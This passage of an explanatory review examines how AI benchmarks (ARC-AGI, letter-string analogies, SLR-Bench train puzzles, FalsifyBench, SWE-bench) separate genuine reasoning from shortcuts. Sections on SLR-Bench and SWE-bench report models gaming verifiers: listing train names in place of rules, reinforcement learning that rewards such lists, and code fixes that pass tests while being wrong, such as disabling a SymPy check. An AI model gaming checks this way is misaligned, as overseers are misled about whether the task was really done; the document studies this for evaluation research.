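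The experiment cannot separate these two explanations. A model that has practised on thousands of digit grids may read them more accurately, so it would make more mistakes with symbols even if it always used the intended rule. Giving the colours different digits would be a better test, because the grids would remain easy to read while the colours' numerical order changed. GPT-5.2 kept around four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when symbols replaced the digits, so that share of its success did not depend on them.

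The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the contests, published its own evidence that models know the format in December 2025 (ARC Prize, 2025) and repeated it in its technical report the following January. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation found this in the model's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC, 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta. The prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours, so the model had recognised the benchmark from the grids of whole numbers alone.

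Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that ARC data are well represented in what the model learned. Their benchmarks keep the official test tasks private, which prevents a model from memorising the answers, but they now think this is not enough. If the private tasks are similar enough to the public ones, a model trained heavily on public material can do well on them without having seen them. They believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they cannot say how much it raises scores or whether developers are doing it on purpose.

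One quoted passage is weak evidence for such a broad claim, though the symbol experiment makes the claim more credible. Using the colour code to translate 3 into green and 6 into magenta is not in itself a shortcut, and it may help a model reason about coloured squares, as the designers intended, rather than just sort numbers.

### Newer models and newer puzzles

Scores have since risen sharply. In the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2, the winning system solved 24 per cent of the private tasks. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner of the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25 per cent, and that four teams passed the 85 per cent needed for the Grand Prize. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard. In that system, several copies of a language model write and test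 programs that transform the grids, and a further step inspects and revises the results. Testing a program against the demonstrations eliminates rules like o3's, which removed all the smallest objects, but not a rule like Claude's for the middle cell, which fits the demonstrations perfectly.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize announced in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is by playing. The best models scored under 1 per cent that spring. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that also preserved its reasoning between moves. According to Faisal's figures for early December, its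 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has reached 70.3 per cent with the standard software and 100 per cent with the software that preserves reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard software with 81.2 per cent, according to the same figures.

People disagree about which of the two scores measures the model. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the surrounding software in its headline. OpenAI had argued the opposite in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did three times as well when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories, and concluded that agents do best when they remember what they have done. If the construct is the ability to learn an unfamiliar game, then having to work without earlier reasoning looks like an auxiliary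 demand. But Chollet and colleagues had listed memory among the abilities ARC-AGI-3 was designed to test, and on that view the standard software measures part of what it should.

These scores don't measure how often the newer models use the intended rules. Beger and colleagues did not classify rules from any model later than the three from 2025, so their figure of 27 per cent can't be assumed to hold for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* makes a related comparison for two models from the spring of 2026. The foundation wrote down the true strategy for each public game, had AI coding tools compare it with the reasoning in 160 replays, and checked the findings by hand. It described types of failure but did not count intended and unintended rules, so the results can't be compared with those from ConceptARC.

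It did find a clear case of a model succeeding with the wrong rule. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves while believing that a click teleported its character. This belief was false, but the level could be finished despite the mistake. The second level required the player to match shapes and push them. Opus kept using a version of its theory, clicking on each target to fill it, and never recovered.

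That second level worked as a diagnostic item, which gives ARC-AGI-3 an advantage over single grids. A player with a false idea of the controls may get through one level but is likely to fail a later one, so luck and loosely fitting rules are poor explanations of Astra's near-perfect score. ARC Prize also found that Astra wrote itself compact notes that expressed each game's mechanics as logical rules. This impressed the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key question was how robust the ability is, and he thought success on these games was weak evidence of ability on open-ended real-world tasks.

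## Letter-string analogies: what failure on altered puzzles shows

GPT-5.2 did worse on ARC puzzles when symbols replaced the digits. It may have lost a shortcut that relied on digits, or the symbols may have been harder for it to process. Since 2023, researchers have debated much the same two explanations for failures on altered letter-string analogies, which are puzzles that fit on one line.

Letter-string analogies are puzzles such as "If abc becomes abd, what does ijk become?" The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed them in the 1980s as a simple setting in which to study how people make analogies. Most people answer ijl, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. But ijd is also defensible, since the last letter in the example turned into a d, and so is ijk, if the rule is to change every c into a d. Because the puzzles have no single correct answer, anyone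 who scores them has to choose one.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose the answers that they thought showed abstract reasoning. Their puzzles used six kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Add the next letter | abcd → abcde |
| Move the last letter forward | abcd → abce |
| Move the first letter back | bcde → acde |
| Remove a repeated letter | abbcd → abcd |
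| Correct a wrong letter | abcwe → abcde |
| Sort | adcbe → abcde |

Webb and colleagues gave the puzzles, along with other kinds of analogy, to university students and to GPT-3, then a leading language model. GPT-3 matched or beat the students in most settings without any training on the tasks. They concluded that such models had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems. GPT-3 is now obsolete, but the argument about what its score meant also applies to newer models.

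### A shuffled alphabet

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that web pages discuss letter-string puzzles, so GPT-3's training data could have included similar ones. They kept the six kinds of change but shuffled the alphabet, and printed the new order above each puzzle. The first half of the new order was x y l k w b f z t n j r q, and the second half was a h v g m u o p d i c s e.

Researchers call this a counterfactual task, a term *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced for altered versions of familiar tasks. One example is arithmetic in base 9, where 27 + 62 is 100 instead of 89. A general method should work about equally well on both versions, while a method tied to the usual conditions should do worse on the altered one.

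One puzzle with this alphabet comes from a later reply by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. If q a h v becomes q a h m, what does k w b f become?

1. The first three letters stay the same, and the last changes from v to m.
2. In the printed alphabet the letters after v are g and m, so the last letter has moved forward two places.
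3. The letters after f are z and t, so the answer is k w b t.

The ordinary alphabet doesn't help here, because m comes nine letters before v and no letter comes nine before f. A solver could still copy the m and answer k w b m, the equivalent of ijd.

Hodel and West gave puzzles like this to GPT-3 and to 121 students. The students' scores stayed high, but GPT-3 got less than 10 per cent right on four of the six kinds of change. It did about as well as before on the other two, removing a repeated letter and sorting, which Hodel and West noted never require a letter that isn't already in the string. GPT-3 therefore failed where it had to find a new letter in the printed alphabet. That could reflect a lack of analogical reasoning, but it could also reflect trouble looking things up in a list.

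In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a list of symbols. People did about equally well throughout, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse as the alphabet changed more, especially with symbols. Their longer study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), gives scores averaged over all the alphabets. People got 75 per cent of the simplest puzzles right and GPT-4 got 45 per cent. On puzzles with one added complication, such as a longer string or doubled letters, people got 36 per cent and GPT-4 got 27 per cent, so people's lead was larger on the simplest puzzles.

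Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, compared adults, children and four newer models on the same short puzzles in three alphabets:

| | Ordinary letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children aged 7 to 9 | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
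| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o easily beat the children on ordinary letters but lost to them on symbols. No one could have predicted that loss from the ordinary scores alone. But the comparison was not quite even, because the models had to answer within ten tokens (words or pieces of words), which left no room to write out any steps.

### Counting as an auxiliary demand

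Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in the published version of their reply, argued that the shuffled alphabet adds an auxiliary demand. The solver has to count precisely to find where letters fall in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were, at distances of up to two places, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time.

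They then tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. It did about as well as people on the shuffled puzzles, whereas ordinary GPT-4 got 21.7 per cent right. When they told the program-writing version not to use programs, it got 22.5 per cent right, so the improvement came from the programs. Letting ordinary GPT-4 reason in words first helped only a little. An earlier version of the reply also reports almost identical results with a new shuffled alphabet, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4 had memorised the puzzles.

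For the puzzle above, GPT-4 numbered the letters without being told to, and its program found that the last letter had moved from position 15 to position 17, counting from zero. GPT-4 then stated the rule in words and wrote a second program to apply it. Lewis and Mitchell replied that numbering the letters went against the spirit of the puzzles, which Hofstadter had meant to be free of arithmetic. They also pointed out that a solver only needs to know what "next" and "previous" mean in the printed order, not that b is the sixth letter. GPT-4 seemed to know this, because it named the next letter or symbol almost perfectly and the previous one at least 97 per cent of the time.

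GPT-4 named the next letter almost every time but misjudged nearly nine in ten distances between letters. Answering "Which letter comes after v?" requires applying a given relation, while answering "How far is m from v?" requires finding the relation between two given letters. An analogy requires both, since the solver has to find the relation in the example before applying it to the new string. Lewis and Mitchell checked only whether GPT-4 could apply a relation, so their check missed its difficulty in finding one.

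This makes it harder to dismiss the counting as a side issue. Seeing how two things are related is a large part of what people mean by analogical reasoning. But someone who knows the ordinary alphabet by heart can see that d follows c without measuring anything. Webb and colleagues add that people also solve unfamiliar problems by converting them into familiar ones, as GPT-4 did when it converted letters to numbers.

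GPT-4 did "about as well as people" overall, but its results varied widely by type of puzzle. The earlier version of the reply lists its 50 errors on 120 puzzles. When it could use programs, GPT-4 solved 64 of the 80 puzzles that involved adding, moving or removing letters, but only 6 of the 20 sorting puzzles and none of the 20 that involved correcting a wrong letter. Nine of its 16 errors in the first group were on puzzles where the added letter skipped a place. In those nine, GPT-4 wrongly assumed that the gap in the example was one place instead of using a program to measure it. This is good evidence that measuring distances was an obstacle.

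Many of the other errors followed a valid rule that the puzzle did not intend. In one sorting puzzle, x k l y w became x y l k w, and GPT-4 had to change h r q a j in the same way. Sorting by the printed alphabet gives j r q a h, but the example also fits "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors followed alternative rules, and accepting them would raise GPT-4's score from 58 to 78 per cent. People's scores would rise too, since Lewis and Mitchell traced 39 per cent of a sample of human errors to alternative rules, compared with 22 per cent for GPT-4 without programs and 6 per cent for GPT-3.

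### What a better control would look like

The critics showed that a high score on puzzles in the ordinary alphabet did not reliably predict how GPT-3 and GPT-4 would do on the same puzzles in another alphabet, but they did not show that the models were incapable of analogy. Webb and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could find and apply many of the rules once it could run programs to measure distances between letters. That result does not establish how GPT-3, an older model that could not run programs, got its original score.

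A tester could separate a missing ability from an added demand by asking about each step on its own, using the same letters as the puzzle. Suppose a model correctly judges the distance between two letters with probability a, and correctly finds a letter at a given distance with probability b. If the errors are independent and nothing else is difficult, it should solve a fraction of about a × b of the puzzles. A model that got 90 per cent on each step should therefore solve about 81 per cent. A puzzle score of 80 per cent would give no sign of a further problem, but a score of 30 per cent would mean that the model was failing at something beyond the two steps. GPT-4 judged distances so poorly that its low puzzle score is little evidence of whether it also lacked anything else.

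The tester could also remove the need to count by printing each letter's position beside it in both the ordinary and the shuffled alphabet. The solver would still have to find the rule. If the gap in scores between the two alphabets then disappeared, counting would be the likely cause.

Stevenson and colleagues ran part of such a control. They asked the models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 did about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the analogies fell from 68 per cent with ordinary letters to 46 per cent with symbols. Trouble finding a symbol in the list can't explain that fall, but trouble judging how far apart the symbols in the example are might, because they did not test it separately.

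Lewis and Mitchell's other experiments give better evidence that counting is not the whole explanation. In one, the solver fills the empty cell in a three-by-three grid of digits. The empty cell is normally at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell put it elsewhere, GPT-4's score fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose slightly, from 72 to 77. The puzzle has no alphabet to count through, and GPT-4 could locate the empty cell in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score. Moving the empty cell may still add an auxiliary demand, since a model trained to continue text may be better at completing the end of a pattern than at filling a gap in the middle.

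### Altered arithmetic problems

The same question comes up with school mathematics. Lewis and Mitchell cite several studies that found language models score lower on altered problems, including *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024). A natural criticism is that altering a problem may make it harder as well as less familiar. If 12 × 5 becomes 17 × 8, for instance, a model may understand the problem but get the multiplication wrong.

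*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses problems designed to avoid this. The model is told that Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and has to say how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Neither number is above seven, so the sum is always easy. Yet GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another.

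They also ran controls that kept the opening sentence but changed the question. One asks how many girls there are in total, which has the same answer, M + 1. The models solved the controls whatever the numbers were, so neither the reading nor the addition explains their failures. Taking the brother's point of view, which the controls don't require, remains a possible cause, but that step is the same for every pair of numbers, so it can't easily explain why the numbers mattered. Models that reason before answering, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better, but their scores still varied with the numbers.

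### The shuffled alphabet in 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, returned to the puzzles from Webb and colleagues' reply with five newer models. Each answered 600 puzzles based on steps of one place in the shuffled alphabet and 600 based on steps of two:

| | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
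| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models scored higher on the two-place puzzles than the people in Webb and colleagues' experiment, who averaged 51.5 per cent. GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, made hardly any mistakes. GPT-4's difficulty with these puzzles was therefore not due to a permanent limit of language models.

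It is less clear what changed. Long and colleagues do not say whether the models could run programs. They also did not test the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much the shuffling lowered each model's score. They used only one shuffled alphabet, from a set of puzzles that had been public since 2024, so some models may have learned it. Testing a newly shuffled alphabet would rule that out.

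The low scores are ambiguous too. On the two-place puzzles that involved correcting a wrong letter, Qwen got 3 per cent right and GLM 7 per cent. Long and colleagues counted only the intended answer as correct and did not classify the errors. On the same kind of puzzle, all ten of GPT-4's wrong answers had followed a valid alternative rule. Qwen's and GLM's wrong answers may have followed a different rule or no rule at all.

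### Invented languages without counting

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, from September 2026, avoids the dispute in another way. Its tasks are unlike ordinary text, but they were designed to exclude counting, on the grounds that knowing a language does not require it. Older models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3, received a description of an invented language, with no examples, and had to write in it or translate between two such languages.

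One experiment checked whether the models were merely repeating odd material from the prompt. GPT-4o received a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When the instruction was to write an ordinary story, the rare pairs typically made up 0.2 per cent of the letter pairs in the output. When the pairs were described as the building blocks of a new language and the instruction was to write a story in that language, they made up 57 per cent. The list was the same both times, so the difference came from the instruction.

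The translation tasks were much harder. In one, the ending -qw marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, and the other tense endings also switched meanings. All the models' answers were closer to the right answer than random strings were. Another task replaced the letters with numbers and punctuation marks, so the prompt and the correct answer had no characters in common. On a 0-to-1 measure of similarity to the right answer, Qwen3 typically scored 0.65 when it reasoned first, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and the two weakest models scored 0.

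Unfamiliar symbols may therefore cause trouble even when the task requires no counting. The last task also had more rules than the one with letters, about 17 rather than 15, so the symbols may not explain the whole drop. The prompts stated every rule, so these experiments test whether a model can follow a strange rule, while a letter-string puzzle also requires it to find the rule.

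## Logic puzzles about trains: listing the answers instead of finding the rule

Someone marking a letter-string puzzle sees only the new string and has to infer the rule that produced it. A benchmark can avoid that inference by asking for the rule itself. In *SLR*, Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) did this with SLR-Bench, a set of logic puzzles about trains. The model reads whether each train is eastbound or westbound, along with facts about its cars, such as their colour and length. It then has to write a rule in the programming language Prolog that explains which trains go east. A program generates each puzzle from a hidden rule, at one of 20 levels of difficulty. The easiest puzzles have two trains and a rule with one condition, and the hardest have 32 trains and a rule with five.

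In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that one model passed hundreds of these puzzles by naming the eastbound trains instead of finding the rule. Asking for a written rule, which looks like better evidence than a string of letters, did not prevent this.

### A red car and a blue car

Their example has only two trains. The first, train0, has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended rule is that a train goes east if it has a red car:

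eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).

The symbol ":-" means "if", and the capital letters T and C can stand for any train and any car, so the rule also applies to trains that are not in the puzzle. The other answer just repeats the labels:

eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

The benchmark's verifier, the program that marks the answers, adds the model's answer to the facts and checks that every eastbound train comes out as eastbound and that no westbound train does. Both answers pass. The verifier can't compare an answer with the hidden rule, because there are many ways to write the same rule. *SLR* counts this tolerance as an advantage and calls the verifier "perfect". It also reports answers that named particular objects, but these made up only 1 per cent of the outputs and never passed, so they looked like a harmless mistake by small models.

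The benchmark's prompt instructs the model to write a rule that begins "eastbound(Train) :-" and is as short as possible. A plain list of trains ignores this, but the verifier doesn't check. Some answers were less obviously lists. In one, GPT-5 wrote, in effect, that a train goes east if it has car0_1, or another named car, and so on up to car10_1. Each car belongs to one train, so this is still a list of trains.

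Helff and colleagues think the second kind of answer suggests that training may encourage models to hide what they are doing. That interpretation goes further than the evidence, because a model that found no rule and was just trying to follow the requested format would write the same thing.

### Renaming every object

To catch both kinds of list, Helff and colleagues devised isomorphic perturbation testing. "Isomorphic" means having the same structure. The test works as follows:

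1. The model writes one answer to the original puzzle.
2. The verifier checks that answer against the original puzzle.
3. A program gives every train and car a new name, so that train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1. Colours, lengths and other attributes stay the same.
4. The verifier checks the same answer against the renamed puzzle.

An answer that passes the first check and fails the second is a reward shortcut. To state this formally, let a puzzle T consist of background facts B, a set E⁺ of statements that should follow (such as "train0 is eastbound") and a set E⁻ of statements that should not (such as "train1 is eastbound"). An answer H passes T if

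B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Let Φ be the one-to-one renaming and T^Φ the renamed puzzle. Then

H is a reward shortcut if H passes T and H fails T^Φ.

Here is how four possible answers to the two-train puzzle would do:

| Answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | passes | passes |
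| train0 goes east | passes | fails |
| A train goes east if it has car0 | passes | fails |
| A train goes east if it has no blue car | passes | passes |

Unlike the shuffled alphabets, this method requires nothing extra of the model, because the verifier checks the same answer twice and the model never sees the renamed puzzle.

### Which models listed names

Helff and colleagues gave 1,000 puzzles to each of 14 models, testing one of them at three reasoning-effort settings. They were interested in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier checks a model's attempts and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds that pass. They found no shortcuts in the models they classed as trained without this method, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Across all the models, they counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier difficulty levels and 458 in the ten harder ones.

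Most of these came from one small model, GPT-5 Nano, which produced 368. The full GPT-5 produced only four. These are the results for the hardest five levels, with 250 puzzles per model:

| | Passed both checks | Shortcuts | Score if shortcuts counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
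| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 1% |

The last column also counts shortcuts as correct, as the original verifier would have done. GPT-5 Nano would have come first on the hardest puzzles, although it found a rule that survived renaming on only 3 per cent of them. Over all 1,000 puzzles it would have scored about 84 per cent, compared with 82 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 Nano had more chances to use shortcuts on the harder levels because it failed to find a rule more often. It listed names on about 57 per cent of the puzzles it could not otherwise solve in levels 6 to 10, 67 per cent in levels 11 to 15, and 76 per cent in levels 16 to 20. This share rose less steeply than the raw number of lists. Failure alone doesn't explain the lists, since GPT-4o failed nearly all the harder puzzles and never passed one by listing names.

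For GPT-5 Mini, the number of shortcuts rose from 0 at low effort to 32 at medium and 84 at high. Helff and colleagues suggest that some of the extra computation may go into finding ways past the verifier. But most of the gain was real by their measure, since the model solved about 250 more puzzles at high effort than at low effort with rules that still worked after renaming, about three times the number of added shortcuts.

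The effect of effort also looks less regular in the group's later results. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* lists 70 shortcuts for GPT-5 Nano at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high. For GPT-OSS 120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, the counts are 4, 57 and 11.

### Does automatic marking explain the difference?

The contrast between models trained with automatic marking and models trained without it is weaker than it appears. Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, because the company doesn't publish the details. They also put Mistral AI's three Ministral models in the group trained without automatic marking. But *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's technical report, describes reinforcement learning on mathematics and code for the reasoning versions, following the recipe in *Magistral* (2025). That recipe uses a rule-based verifier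 for mathematics and test cases for code. If Helff and colleagues tested the reasoning versions, as their description implies, the Ministral results belong in the other group.

Two OLMo-3 models, which definitely had this training, also produced no shortcuts. OLMo-3.1, which had more of it, produced 13 in 1,000 puzzles. That fits the idea that longer training encourages shortcuts, but the effect is small.

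By July 2026, the leaderboard had 56 entries, counting different effort settings separately, and included no GPT-6 models. OpenAI's models accounted for 1,111 of the 1,143 shortcuts. GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had none, and Gemini 3 Flash was nearly as accurate as GPT-5. GPT-5.4 Mini, a newer OpenAI model, also had none, so not all of the company's small models took shortcuts. These comparisons can't isolate the cause, because the models differ in much more than whether a verifier scored their answers.

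### Training with two verifiers

Helff and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which only the verifier differed. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, which had not yet gone through its usual reinforcement learning, on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. One copy earned rewards from the original verifier and the other from a verifier that used renamed objects. They measured both kinds of reward in both runs, with a maximum of 10.

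In the run with the original verifier, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward for fitting the given labels kept rising, while the reward for rules that still worked after renaming levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

The usual way of calculating rewards shows how this can happen. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, describe a common method in which a model writes several answers to the same question and training compares each reward with the group's average. Leaving out a scaling step, the comparison is

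advantage of an answer = its reward − average reward of the group

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a hard puzzle, each scored 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average of the eight. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. If the verifier accepts one answer that is a list of names and the other seven fail, the average is 1/8. The list then has an advantage of 7/8 and the others have −1/8, so the model becomes more likely to write lists. A list is most likely to be the only passing answer on hard puzzles. With the renaming verifier, the list fails like the others, so training doesn't reinforce it.

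The experiment is good evidence that training with a verifier that has this gap can lead a model to list names, and that closing the gap can prevent it. It consisted of one run with each verifier, on one small model. It can't show that GPT-5 Nano learned to list names in the same way, since nobody outside OpenAI knows which tasks and verifiers the company used. Automatic marking in general also seems too broad an explanation, because the finished OLMo-3 7B model produced no shortcuts after the usual reinforcement learning.

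Gupta and Joshi's review of 58 studies of verifier errors supports the narrower explanation. They concluded that the harm depends less on how often a verifier is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. In one experiment they describe, the verifier for arithmetic problems rewarded wrong answers that contained the word "python". Accuracy after training was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an accurate verifier. When a trigger of this kind worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Listing the trains always satisfies the original verifier and is easy to repeat from one puzzle to the next.

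### Lists without names

The renaming test catches only answers that depend on the names of objects, so it misses unintended rules that depend only on attributes. "No blue car" passes both checks in the two-train puzzle, but a train with a single green car would distinguish it from the intended rule. A model could also describe each eastbound train in turn: a train goes east if it has a long red car with a railing, or a short white car with a full wall, and so on. If no westbound train matched any of the descriptions, this answer would pass the renaming test even though it still lists the examples, using descriptions instead of names.

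Helff and colleagues count every answer that survives renaming as genuine rule induction, so their accuracy figures are upper limits. A simple further check would be to have the program that generates the puzzles make new trains, label them with the hidden rule, and test whether the model's rule gives the same labels. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) use a similar check in *Hero's Journey*, a benchmark set in a text adventure. They choose examples that contain enough information to recover the target rule, and they have the model both act on the rule in new cases and state it.

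The test can also be too strict. If a model wrote "a train with a red car, or train7", it would have found most of the pattern, but the answer would count as a shortcut if train7 had no red car. A more basic limit, which Helff and colleagues acknowledge, is that all their evidence comes from train puzzles. In mathematics, for example, there may be no names that one can change without changing the right answer. Gupta and Joshi likewise describe such checks as task-specific.

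### FalsifyBench

The train puzzles give the model a fixed set of examples, and the designers have to make sure those examples rule out bad answers. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) instead lets the model choose examples. Its game adapts Wason's 2-4-6 task to categories of things. The model might see a pocketed bat, a skimmer (a bird) and a tarsier, and have to work out that the hidden category is "animal". On each turn it states its current guess, proposes three more items, and learns only whether they fit the category. It has 20 turns, and a wrong final answer doesn't end the game.

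Which examples are useful depends on how the guess is related to the hidden category. Bertolazzi and colleagues take this analysis from a 1987 paper by the psychologists Klayman and Ha. If the category is "animal", it works out like this:

| Current guess | Relation to "animal" | Items that could refute the guess |
|---|---|---|
| vertebrate | too narrow | three insects, which conform |
| living thing | too broad | three trees, which do not conform |
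| thing that flies | partly overlaps | three aeroplanes, which do not conform, or three snails, which do |

The designers drew the opening examples from a subcategory of the answer, so a model's first guess was usually too narrow and it had to test examples outside that guess. Proposing a trout, a frog and an eagle would not show a model that "vertebrate" is too narrow, just as proposing 8, 10, 12 does not reveal a guess that is too narrow in Wason's task.

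Twelve models each played 100 games. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, 75 per cent, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68 per cent. GPT-5 Nano won only 12 per cent. The more often models tested items they expected to fit the rule, the fewer games they tended to win (rank correlation −0.779). Such items made up 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, but 66 to 82 per cent for the models not trained to reason at length.

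The same pattern appeared in an analysis of individual games that allowed for overall differences between models, so it is less likely to arise only because stronger models are better both at choosing tests and at guessing categories. It is still a correlation, and the game is designed to reward looking outside the guess. Each model played against a second copy of itself, which gave the feedback and sometimes got it wrong. Bertolazzi and colleagues compared samples of that feedback with a person's judgements and found that the errors had little effect on who won.

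Listing the opening examples would not win this game, because the final answer has to match the hidden category. The models could still consider rules that fitted the examples by accident. In 92 per cent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it considered at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels.

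## Coding benchmarks: programs that pass the tests without solving the task

The original verifier for the train puzzles accepted any answer that gave the right labels for the trains listed. Most coding benchmarks have a similar weakness, because their verifiers run a program on a few chosen inputs and check the results. SWE-bench (2023), the best known of these benchmarks, tests whether AI models can fix real software.

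### How SWE-bench marks a fix

The 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on an issue, meaning a reported fault or a requested change, that a developer had already dealt with and supplied tests for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how solutions are marked. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the developer's fix, but not the tests. Once the model has changed the code, the benchmark runs tests that failed on the old code, which should now pass if the fix works, and tests that passed on the old code, which should still pass unless the change has broken something else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

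In 2024 OpenAI had software developers remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench, and 500 of the remaining tasks became SWE-bench Verified, the version AI companies have mostly cited.

Here is an invented example of how a wrong fix can pass. A calendar program gives February 28 days in every year, and a user complains that 2024 should have 29. The developer's fix follows the real calendar, in which a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. The developer then adds two tests, one that 2024 gives 29 and one that 2023 gives 28. A model submits this instead, where "year % 4" means the remainder after dividing the year by 4:

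return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28

It passes both tests, but it wrongly treats 1900 and 2100 as leap years. The rule is a shortcut, and a test for 1900 would have been a diagnostic item. The developer had little reason to write one, because the tests only had to check a fix that handled 1900 correctly. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) attributes SWE-bench's weak tests to the fact that developers write tests to check one particular fix, while a benchmark needs tests that separate all the good fixes from the bad ones.

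Researchers who study automatic program repair call a fix "plausible" if it passes its tests and "correct" if it does what the software is supposed to do. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), benchmark scores often obscure this difference by counting a fix as "resolved" when it has only passed some tests.

### Passing fixes that failed further tests

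SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed along with the original fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the projects' own tests on passing fixes from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified. This alone showed that 7.8 per cent of those fixes were wrong.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests on which the AI's fix and the developer's fix would give different results, and it succeeded for 29.6 per cent of the passing fixes. An issue may leave some behaviour open, so a different result is not necessarily a mistake. They therefore inspected 77 of these fixes by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of them certainly wrong. Overall, they estimated that about 11 per cent of passing fixes were wrong and that this had raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points. *Probe to Generate* (Li,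 Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 29.6 per cent as the share of incorrect fixes, which is well over twice Wang and colleagues' estimate.

One of the wrong fixes was for SymPy, a mathematics library. In a certain mode, SymPy refused to create ordinary points because a faulty check treated their coordinates as imaginary. The AI tool switched off the check in that mode, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

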